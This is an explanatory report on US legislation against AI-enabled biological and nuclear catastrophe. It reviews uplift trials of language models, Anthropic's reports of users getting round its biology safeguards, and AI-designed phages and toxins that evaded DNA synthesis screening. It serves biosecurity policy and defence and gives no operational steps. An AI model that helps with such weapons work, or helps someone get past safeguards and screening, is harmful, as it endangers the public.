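# US legislation against AI-enabled biological and nuclear catastrophe: existing controls, their gaps and the evidence of AI uplift

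## What a weapon takes, what AI might add and where law can intervene

United States law on AI-enabled biological and nuclear catastrophe consists of the statutes, regulations and government policies that could stop AI systems from helping someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, and the bills in Congress that would add to them. Most of this law predates such systems. Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, and the main controls on dangerous pathogens date from the 1990s and early 2000s. They were written with people, materials and documents in mind, rather than software that can explain a laboratory method to anyone who asks. How well these older controls work against AI-enabled threats depends on what a weapon requires and which of those requirements an AI system can meet.

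### The stages of a weapons effort

A biological weapons effort has roughly five stages: learning which agents cause harm and how people work with them (knowledge), choosing or altering an agent (design), obtaining or making a sample (acquisition), growing it in quantity and keeping it stable (production), and exposing people to it (delivery). The order is looser in practice, because a failed batch means going back a stage or two. In ordinary research, biologists call this loop the design-build-test-learn cycle. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, used that cycle to identify where AI helps. It found that specialised biological AI helps most with ideas and design, and to some extent with learning from results. Building and testing remain physical work, and there is no biological threat until someone has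 produced the agent.

People with good credentials have failed at that physical work. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and written protocols to follow but still failed at a laboratory step, one of several things that went wrong for the cult. He probably lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people do not or cannot write down. Sandbrink argues that muscle memory, such as the feel of a pipette, is largely out of a chatbot's reach, but that a chatbot might pass on small undocumented tweaks to a protocol, since a person could put them into words. It might also pull together know-how that is normally scattered across several specialisms.

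AI may lower some parts of the skill barrier but not others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the evidence on uplift, meaning the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they use an AI system rather than the tools they would otherwise use. It concludes that uplift exists but occurs mainly in digital tasks, though it also cites an analysis arguing that researchers have overstated the tacit-knowledge barrier.

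Governments also struggled with biological weapons. According to Sandbrink, the need to coordinate large teams in secret held back the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. The United States left the weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they spoiled quickly and might have harmed friendly troops.

A nuclear effort has four stages: getting fissile material, designing a device, fabricating it and delivering it. The main obstacle is getting the material, which must be highly enriched uranium or plutonium. To make its own uranium for a bomb, a country needs an enrichment plant. To make plutonium, it needs a reactor and a plant to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. These facilities take years and a great deal of money to build, and they depend on equipment that few suppliers sell and that inspectors and intelligence services watch for. The Manhattan Project spent most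 of its budget on producing material and only a small share on the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs. A terrorist group could not make the material itself, so it would have to steal or buy it.

Building a nuclear weapon also takes skill, but that skill is useless without fissile material, which can't be grown from a small sample as a microbe can. This is the main reason to treat the two weapons separately when asking about AI, whose most direct contribution is information. Better information might help a determined person make more progress with the lab work for a biological weapon. It doesn't reduce the largest obstacle to a nuclear weapon, which is obtaining the material, unless it helps someone produce or steal it.

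### Two kinds of AI, three kinds of user

General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge quantities of text and respond to requests in ordinary language. The most capable at any given time are called frontier models, though each bill in Congress defines the term in its own way. Biological design tools learn from biological data instead, and predict or design proteins, genes or whole genomes. Sandbrink introduced that name in 2023 because he thought the two posed different dangers. He argued that language models could give more people access to existing capabilities, while design tools could extend what the most capable people can do, perhaps to creating pathogens worse than any found in nature. He called much of this speculative at the time.

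Some of what AI might add is now less speculative. The National Academies judged in 2025 that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. Chan and colleagues report that researchers have since used genome models to generate 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. They add that no published study has used AI to design a new human pathogen and validated it in the laboratory.

The two kinds of AI are also merging, because a language model can now operate specialist tools for a user. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a system that plans gene-editing experiments and that junior researchers used to make successful edits. The two still differ in a way that matters for regulation, because a developer can train a language model to refuse a dangerous request, but refusal makes little sense for a design tool that mostly takes in sequences and structures and has no representation of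 what the user intends. Safeguards for design tools therefore have to come from outside the tool, such as rules about who may use it and checks on the sequences it produces.

What AI adds depends on the person using it:

- **A novice** gains information and some troubleshooting, then runs into the bench. Sandbrink raises a less obvious worry, which is that if AI makes the work look feasible, more people will try it, and one of them may succeed.
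- **A trained scientist** may gain more than a novice. Chan and colleagues reason that even basic university training lets someone ask precise questions and judge the replies, and that an expert in a neighbouring field can use AI to bridge the gap. A specialist in the relevant field mostly gains speed and breadth. Insiders are a separate problem, since someone with legitimate access to a laboratory can bypass many of the checks that would stop an outsider.
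- **A state programme** starts from a high base and so gains less in relative terms. But it has the staff, private data and facilities to turn a modest improvement into something serious.

The boundaries between these groups may be moving. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), argues that capabilities once confined to state-sponsored programmes are increasingly available to new actors. It attributes this to AI together with cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation, so its claim does not isolate the effect of AI.

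### Seven places where law can act

Law can interrupt a weapons effort at several points, and a different part of the government looks after each.

| Control point | What the law or policy covers | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Making, acquiring or using a weapon, or helping someone else to | Department of Justice, with the FBI as investigator |
| The material | Listed pathogens and toxins; uranium and plutonium | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Department of Agriculture for pathogens; Nuclear Regulatory Commission for civilian nuclear material; National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) for weapons material |
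| The DNA order | Checks on made-to-order DNA and on the customer | White House for the policy; National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for the technical standards |
| The equipment | Machines that make DNA; plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium | White House and NIST for DNA machines; Nuclear Regulatory Commission for civilian nuclear plants |
| The export | Pathogens, laboratory equipment, nuclear goods and know-how | Commerce Department for most goods with both civilian and military uses; Nuclear Regulatory Commission for nuclear material and reactors; Energy Department, through NNSA, for nuclear know-how; State Department for arms |
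| The secret | Nuclear weapons information | Energy Department |
| The model | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department |

The pathogen row refers to select agents, the pathogens and toxins on a federal list whose possession, use and transfer require registration. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing by Congress's own research staff, the programme that runs the list is the only overarching federal scheme for biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable legal penalties, and it covers only certain agents. (The criminal ban on biological weapons is a separate matter. It punishes a weapons effort and does not supervise laboratories.)

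The DNA order has its own row because it is the step at which a computer file becomes a physical molecule. Nucleic acid synthesis screening means checking the customer and the requested sequence before filling an order for custom DNA or RNA. Chan and colleagues call synthesis a critical control point. Screening is attractive to a legislator because it works the same way whether the customer got the sequence from a chatbot, a design tool or a journal. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, weaken this control because an outside company may never see the sequence.

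Export law also applies inside the United States, where releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export". A conversation in an American laboratory can therefore need a licence. Export controls matter more than the other points of intervention against a foreign state programme, because such a programme may never come before American prosecutors or buy from American DNA suppliers.

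Secrecy is the biggest legal difference between nuclear and biological weapons. The Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapons information as Restricted Data from the moment it exists, no matter who came up with it. Biology has no equivalent category, and scientists routinely publish pathogen genomes and laboratory methods. Language models have been trained on that literature.

The AI model is the newest control point and the earliest in the chain, because it is the only one where controls target the AI's help itself. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models by agreement with their developers. If a developer plans to publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, any control on the model has to come before release. Chan and colleagues observe that monitoring, revocation and output screening all depend on the developer still controlling the system.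 Once the weights are public, those safeguards can't be enforced.

### Which instruments bind whom

A company or individual that takes no federal money has to obey statutes and regulations. Executive orders bind it only through a statute, and funding conditions and voluntary agreements apply only if it agrees to them.

A **statute** is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress enacts over his veto. It can bind everyone in the country and can carry prison terms. A **regulation** is a rule that an agency writes under authority granted by a statute. It has the same force on private parties, but it can't go beyond that authority, so an agency may be unable to cover a new technology.

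An **executive order** is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can create duties for private companies only under a power that Congress has already granted. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make developers report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which shows how easily a new president can undo such a policy.

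A **funding condition** is a requirement attached to federal money. The DNA screening policy that the White House released on 5 November 2026, for example, requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. It places no such duty on privately financed laboratories or hobbyists.

A **voluntary agreement** depends on the signatory's willingness to keep it. The heads of leading AI companies signed one with President Trump in September 2026. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press story of 4 December 2026 carried by WPXI, describes the agreement as mostly voluntary steps, such as internal and external safety audits.

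Statutes back the controls at five of the seven points: persons, listed pathogens, nuclear material, exports and nuclear secrets. At the two points closest to AI-assisted biology, the DNA order and the model, federal control rests mainly on funding conditions and voluntary agreements. Neither binds someone working alone with private money, who is the main concern in the novice scenario.

### Congress in December 2026

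Closing those gaps would take a statute, and any bill now pending has little time left to pass. The Congressional Research Service found in mid-November 2026 that Congress had enacted no law establishing broad regulatory authority over AI development and use. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when every bill it has not enacted lapses. Sponsors must then reintroduce their bills, as Senator Bernie Sanders intends to do with his proposed ban on superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. President Trump keeps his veto. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto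 takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). If every Democrat voted together, a bill would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and eleven Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override a veto. Senators of both parties were already negotiating an AI safety bill in September, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, but the Associated Press found no consensus in early December on what a final law should contain, or on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter. The annual defence bill is the most likely way to pass AI legislation before January, and the AI provisions with the most momentum there concern chip sales to China.

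## Trials of language models as help with biological weapons

Whether Congress needs to act, and how quickly, depends partly on how much language models help people build biological weapons. Researchers study this with safe substitute tasks because they can't ask people to build a weapon and count the successes. Most disagreements about the evidence are about how closely these tasks resemble building a real weapon.

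### How a trial measures uplift

An uplift trial compares people who have a language model with a control group who have the same resources, usually an ordinary internet connection, but no model. Without a control group, researchers can't tell whether a novice who succeeds with a chatbot would also have succeeded with Google and YouTube. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the model, so differences in talent and background should roughly even out if enough people take part.

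Trials range from exams to weeks of laboratory work. Exams are cheap and a computer can mark them, but they don't test whether someone can carry out the work. In some trials, participants write a plan or laboratory protocol, which experts then grade. This is closer to what an attacker would need, but no one tries out the plan or protocol, and a grader may give high marks to one that reads well but would fail in practice. In bench trials, participants handle real cells and DNA, and researchers measure the outcome, such as whether the cells survived. These trials are slow and expensive, so there are very few of them.

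Results also depend on whether the model's safeguards are on. A trial with safeguards on tests the product available to the public, and may show little uplift simply because the model refused to answer. Turning them off shows what the model could do for someone who had got past the safeguards, or who had downloaded an open-weight model and removed them. Trials also take months to run and publish, by which time developers have usually released better models.

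### Early trials and the virology test

RAND, an American think-tank, published one of the first trials in January 2024. In it, 36 participants, ranging from novices to experts, planned a biological attack on paper, either with one of two language models or with the internet alone. Participants using one model scored slightly below the internet-only group, and those using the other scored slightly above it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The novices' plans had flaws that made success extremely unlikely. But the participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to help, so the trial was partly a test of the safeguards in place in 2023.

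In the same month, OpenAI reported a trial of a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and graders marked their written answers out of ten. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. These gains weren't statistically significant either. If they were real, the experts benefited more than the students, contrary to the common assumption that novices have the most to gain.

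By 2025 the models had become much better at answering biology questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Virologists usually learn such troubleshooting from experience. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of experts on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about the level of a team of top virologists.

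The test has no control group and measures what a model knows, so it can't show uplift by itself, though it has influenced developers' decisions about safeguards. The format partly explains the experts' low scores, because it requires picking every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. A person guessing at random on a list of four statements would be right one time in sixteen.

Anthropic ran its own planning trials, in which people with little relevant training drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. In March 2025 the company reported mild uplift and said that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Its *System card* for Claude Opus 4, released two months later, reports further acquisition trials, expert probing and several automated tests. Based on these, Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help its "AI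 Safety Level 3" was meant to guard against, and it released the model under that level's stricter safeguards. It did so without having shown that Opus 4 would let a novice build a weapon. A bill that covered every model whose developer could not rule out such help would apply to far more models than a bill that required proof of it.

### Novices at a computer

The clearest evidence of uplift comes from tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. They wanted to improve on earlier trials, some of which had only eight to ten participants and tested one model at a time.

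Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using models and working without them. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and design tasks. Most of them did only one task, either with models or without them. The models, all from 2025, included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

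With models, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer with and without models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, while experts scored 22%. The novices with models also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that had expert scores.

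This comparison somewhat favours the novices. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult a language model or a colleague. Some of the novices had worked testing language models, so they probably knew more about prompting than most people. The virology scores also come from the group of ten. But those ten served as their own controls, and the rise from 5% to 28% is too large for differences in talent to explain.

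The most informative result may come from a long virology design problem on which the models made no difference. People without models scored 58% and people with them 53%. Everyone who attempted the problem received the published paper that described the underlying method. Zhang and colleagues think this was the main reason the models did not help, although part of the instructions also went missing and some models refused. If they are right, much of a model's help to a novice is in finding the right source and recognising it as the right one.

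Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25%, while the best model by itself scored 49%. So the novices were ignoring or garbling good advice, and would have scored higher if they had learned to trust the model more.

*Novice Uplift?*, a sceptical commentary on the study, points out that the absolute scores remain low. The criticism is fair, since 17% accuracy means being wrong about five times out of six. A mistake in a laboratory is also more serious than a wrong answer on an exam, because it can waste a week and ruin a batch of cells, and the person may not find out which step was at fault.

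### The laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work in biology. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave 153 people access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with language models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Previous laboratory studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer.

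The participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included items they didn't need. The model group could use the leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through several generations, joining pieces of DNA into a larger molecule (molecular cloning), and producing the virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

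| Task | Language models and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Using a pipette accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The bottom row shows the main measure, which the team had chosen in advance, and on it the models gave no advantage. Four of the 77 people in the model group finished (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). If one more person had finished in the model group and one fewer in the internet group, the rates would have been 6.5% and 5.3%, and the trial would have appeared to show a small benefit from AI.

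The model group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's rate is held at 6.6%, that interval runs from about one finisher among the 77 people with models to about 13. The data are therefore compatible with models that greatly reduce a novice's chances of finishing and with models that more than double them. With five finishers in the internet group, the model group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test.

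Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, or about 14 and 31 people. They calculate that, at the much lower completion rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Before the results came out, experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. They clearly misjudged how many novices would finish, but they may have been right about the models' relative effect. Their forecast implies a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the interval.

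Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's ability. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. This is the trial's best evidence of modest uplift, but it is weaker than a result on the main measure would have been, because the team decided on the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

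The more detailed results mostly favour the models. Participants who had them succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner than those who didn't. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the model group than of the control group succeeded. The exception was the last step of molecular cloning, where participants needed the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific fragments and reagents. The models often got these wrong.

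Between the second week and the eighth, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model. Heavy users did no better in cell culture than light users. Four in ten participants with access to a model never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of sick cells is an obvious thing to ask about.

The participants' work was easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Active Site provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, and treated the tasks separately, so no one had to carry a single project from start to finish. The virus was also simpler to make than influenza. But the trial did not allow participants to study at night, ask other people for help or keep trying for longer than eight weeks, all of which an attacker could do.

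### What developers report about their 2026 models

Developers have continued to test newer models, sometimes with experts. In a trial described in Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic ran two more paper exercises, one on virology protocols and the other on a catastrophic attack scenario. Biologists with a model earned 64% of the marks, against 37% for the internet-only group, and this time the difference was statistically significant. But according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's testing, no participant in the catastrophe exercise produced a plan that graders judged both credible and heavily improved by the model.

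Anthropic now sorts its models by two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people who have basic technical training make and use a known weapon. To reach CB-2, which covers novel weapons, a model would need to be able to stand in for a world-leading expert or a top research team.

In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had CB-1 capabilities but had not reached CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The version for general use, Claude Fable 5, has extra safeguards on biology. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 between the two thresholds in July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 did the same for those models in September.

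OpenAI has a comparable level called "High", for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It first applied the label to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, as a precaution, and to GPT-5 a month later. Google also tightened its precautions in 2025. Each company writes its own thresholds, chooses the tests and decides whether a model has passed.

Developers can also see how people use their products. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases in which users got round its safeguards. Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity and found about 35 separate research efforts that might be a concern, according to KEYT, a California television station. The company banned the accounts but withheld the names of the people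 and their institutions. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes the company calling them "working scientists" and adding, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

That caveat conflicts with Engadget's headline. Research on dangerous pathogens has legitimate purposes, and Anthropic could see what these people typed but not why. The cases provide little evidence about terrorism, but they show that trained people with laboratory access consider the models useful enough to evade restrictions to use them. No laboratory trial has tested people like that.

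### Tacit skill and the chain of steps

Sceptics of AI-enabled bioterrorism usually point first to the tacit knowledge the work requires. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* adds that the odds of success fall quickly with each extra step, because every step has to work. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is less than 1%, and a model that helps with only one or two steps won't change that much. Making one step certain to succeed would only double the overall chance, to about 1.6%.

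The same multiplication is less reassuring if the model helps a little with every step. Raising the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50% to 70%, about the 1.4-fold gain that Hong and colleagues estimate for a typical task, raises the overall chance from about 0.8% to about 8%. The laboratory trial did not find such compounding across its three core tasks, but too few participants finished them to rule it out.

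The chain argument also assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the others. In the laboratory trial, people had to pass cell culture before they could attempt the virus work. Allowing for that rule, if success at each task had been unrelated, about 3% of the model group and 2% of the internet group would have completed the core tasks. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. With nine finishers in total, the difference could be luck, but it fits the common experience that some people are good at laboratory work and succeed at one task after another. Those people matter more for security than the average novice.

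Tacit skill may be only part of the barrier. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be among the hard tasks, because it relies on sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet-only group managed it without one. More than 80% of both groups failed at molecular cloning, where much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right sequences and reagents. SecureBio and RAND also analysed the participants' conversations with the models. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding novices back.

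This is the most worrying reading of a result that many people found reassuring. Newer models make fewer mistakes on tests of this kind of knowledge, so they could remove part of the obstacle insofar as novices failed because the chatbot was wrong. A better chatbot would make little difference if they failed because they lacked manual skill. Sceptics still have a strong argument because of what the trial left out. No one has published a trial of whether AI helps with production or delivery, the stages that even governments found difficult.

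### Public information and self-graded tests

Another objection is that a chatbot only repeats what anyone can look up. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic described the alarming answers chatbots gave scientists as publicly available information that doesn't enable real-world harm. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who had obtained such answers, said a chatbot had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask.

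A novice with a search engine has to know what to search for and which results to believe, which the objection that the information is already public overlooks. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting everything together in one reply is very different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing to find them. The computer-based study supports him, because its control group had access to the internet and still got only about one question in twenty right. The objection holds up better for laboratory work, where the internet-only group did about as well on the main outcome as the group with a language model.

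The objection is also awkward for the companies that make it. Anthropic can't easily claim that its models' answers add nothing to what a search engine provides while also classing those models as significant help to people with basic training. The two positions are compatible only if safeguards keep the public product harmless, and Zhang and colleagues found that about 90% of participants with models gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards. In their abstract, they write that participants reported little difficulty, but not mentioning a problem is weaker evidence than saying there was none. The safeguards dated from 2025, and developers say they have since strengthened them.

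When developers test their own models, some critics suspect them of exaggerating the danger to make their products look powerful, while others suspect them of playing it down because a higher classification means more expensive safeguards and possibly a delayed release. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2 rests on the company's own judgement in a case it admits is close, and outsiders would need access to the model without its safeguards to check it. Anthropic lists red-teaming with the government's testing centre, CAISI, among the checks on Opus 4.5, but the company still decides what the results mean.

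The outside studies also vary in their independence from AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped to pay for the Active Site trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance, kept the assessors blind to the groups and gave funders no authority over the design. The trial did not show that the models were formidable. Its headline result is more useful to developers who want their products to look harmless, but the wide interval makes it weak support for that claim.

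### The missing bench trial

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a bench trial of 2026 models. Most participants in the Active Site trial spent their first weeks with o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, which their developers have since replaced several times. Paper exercises and exams can't substitute for a bench trial, since 2025's models did well on them but made little measurable difference in the laboratory. New benchmarks have the same limitation. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) uses a simulator to check whether a model's cloning plans would work, and its developers acknowledge that it doesn't measure whether the model improves results at the bench.

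Repeating the 2025 trial with newer models would help, but a trial of the same size could easily be just as inconclusive. If 6.6% of the internet group finished again, a trial would need between 250 and 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than three times as many as Active Site recruited. A cheaper option would be to give people more time, or to choose a main outcome that more of them can reach, though this would move the trial further from the full task.

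Researchers should run a separate trial with experts, because Anthropic's paper-based exercises suggest that people with doctorates benefit from the models, and a trained attacker is more plausible than one with no laboratory experience. Active Site says it plans to repeat its trial as models improve and that the method could extend to doctoral students. Developers would have to switch off their safeguards for such a trial, as they did in 2025, but no law requires them to.

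## AI tools that design proteins and genomes

Unlike the chatbots in those trials, which gave users explanations, a biological design tool generates a proposed molecule, and the user has to know what to do with it.

### What goes in and what comes out

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Some tools, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predict the shape from the chain. AlphaFold learned to do this from about 200,000 proteins whose shapes scientists had worked out by experiment. Other tools, such as RFdiffusion, help design new proteins. The user specifies features the protein should have, such as a site that binds to a particular target, and RFdiffusion generates a new shape. A second program then looks for a chain of amino acids that should fold into that shape.

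Genome language models work more like chatbots, but they generate DNA sequences. The user supplies a short stretch of DNA and the model continues it letter by letter. The best known is Evo 2, developed by the Palo Alto nonprofit Arc Institute with Stanford University and others. It was trained on trillions of letters of DNA from across the living world.

All these tools produce a computer file. They have learned what working sequences tend to look like, but that doesn't guarantee that a new one will work. A protein may fold wrongly, or cells may make too little of it, and a single wrong letter in a genome can be fatal. Someone therefore has to make the DNA, put it into cells and test whether it works. Some designs pass this test easily. *Generative AI for Biosciences* (2025) describes esmGFP, an AI-designed fluorescent protein that glowed when researchers made it, even though it differs a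 good deal from any found in nature.

### What the tools could not do in early 2025

In a March 2025 report, a National Academies committee looked at three harmful uses of design tools, from the simplest to the most complex. It found that the tools could already redesign toxins, but expected any harm to stay local because toxins don't spread from person to person. Making an existing pathogen more dangerous was harder. A tool might predict a few specific features connected with virulence, but virulence depends on many interacting genes and on evolutionary pressures, and there was too little data on either. No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do it.

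Much of this reasoning depends on a lack of data, so the committee advised the Defense Department and the body now called CAISI to watch for the missing data to appear, an approach it called an "if-then" strategy. If researchers establish clear links between viral sequences and virulence, the government should test whether models can predict or design virulence. If a model can "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus" (one able to copy itself), the government should assess the risk of weapons. The committee also urged federal agencies to fund large public biological datasets to advance medicine, which could lead to some of these conditions being met sooner.

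### Sixteen viruses from 285 designs

Part of the assessment was soon out of date. On 17 September 2025 a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford posted a paper on bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. The journal *Science* published the peer-reviewed version on 6 August 2026. The team started from ΦX174, a harmless and much-studied phage with 11 genes and 5,386 letters of DNA, and used the Evo models to write new genomes of the same general kind. The models produced around 700,000 candidates, according to Engadget's *AI is now making new viruses*. The researchers picked 285, made them and tested them on a harmless strain of *E. coli*. Sixteen of the 285 (5.6%) worked.

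There is a dispute about how new these viruses were. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) reports that the most unusual one had 392 mutations compared with its nearest natural relative. The two genomes were 93% identical, which would make the new phage a separate species under some definitions. Thirteen of the sixteen phages had mutations that no known natural sequence contains. One used a packaging protein from a distantly related phage, a swap that earlier engineers had tried without success.

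In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the pseudonymous blogger eukaryote (2026) is unimpressed because the team had given the models extra training on nearly 15,000 sequences from ΦX174's family before having them generate something similar. The blogger compares this to training a chatbot on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, then prompting it with the opening line and announcing that it can write poetry. Simon Jackson, a phage researcher at Waikato University, notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that half of the working phages had picked up further mutations, which suggests that natural evolution helped to finish the designs.

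So the models generated variations on a well-known virus, with many close relatives to learn from. That falls short of the design from scratch that the National Academies had ruled out, but it comes close to their trigger for a weapons assessment. Although only one design in 18 worked, anyone who tests a few hundred can expect several to work, and I would say that meets the "predictably" condition for a phage.

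A human virus would be much harder to design than a phage. An infected culture of bacteria shows within hours whether a phage works, so a failed design wastes little time. No laboratory test shows reliably how well a virus would spread among people, and the National Academies found that the tools were poor at predicting it. Genome length is another obstacle, because the number of designs to build and test grows far faster than the cost of computing as genomes get longer, according to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society.

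The Stanford team wants to use phages as medicine. A mixture of its designs overcame *E. coli* strains that had become resistant to ΦX174. Antibiotic-resistant infections are a large and growing problem, and a rule that stopped this research would hold back a possible treatment.

### Redesigned toxins and DNA screening

About two weeks after the phage preprint, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) supported the Academies' other judgement, that AI could already redesign toxins. The Microsoft-led team tested whether the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders would recognise proteins of concern that open-source AI tools had rewritten. In this rewriting, which the team calls paraphrasing, the amino acids change but the shape, and perhaps the function, stays the same.

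The screening software often missed the altered toxins. One product flagged about 23% of them, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, and detection sometimes fell to zero for variants of one toxin. Microsoft told the vendors privately and worked with them for ten months on a fix. After most vendors updated their products, average detection rose to 72%.

AIChE's report on the study, *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), gives a much better figure, with only about 3% of potentially dangerous sequences still getting through. The 72% is an average over all the altered proteins, while the 3% refers to those the researchers considered most likely to work. Most of what the updated software misses should therefore be harmless. But that conclusion depends on a computer prediction of which proteins would work, because the researchers made none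 of the toxins.

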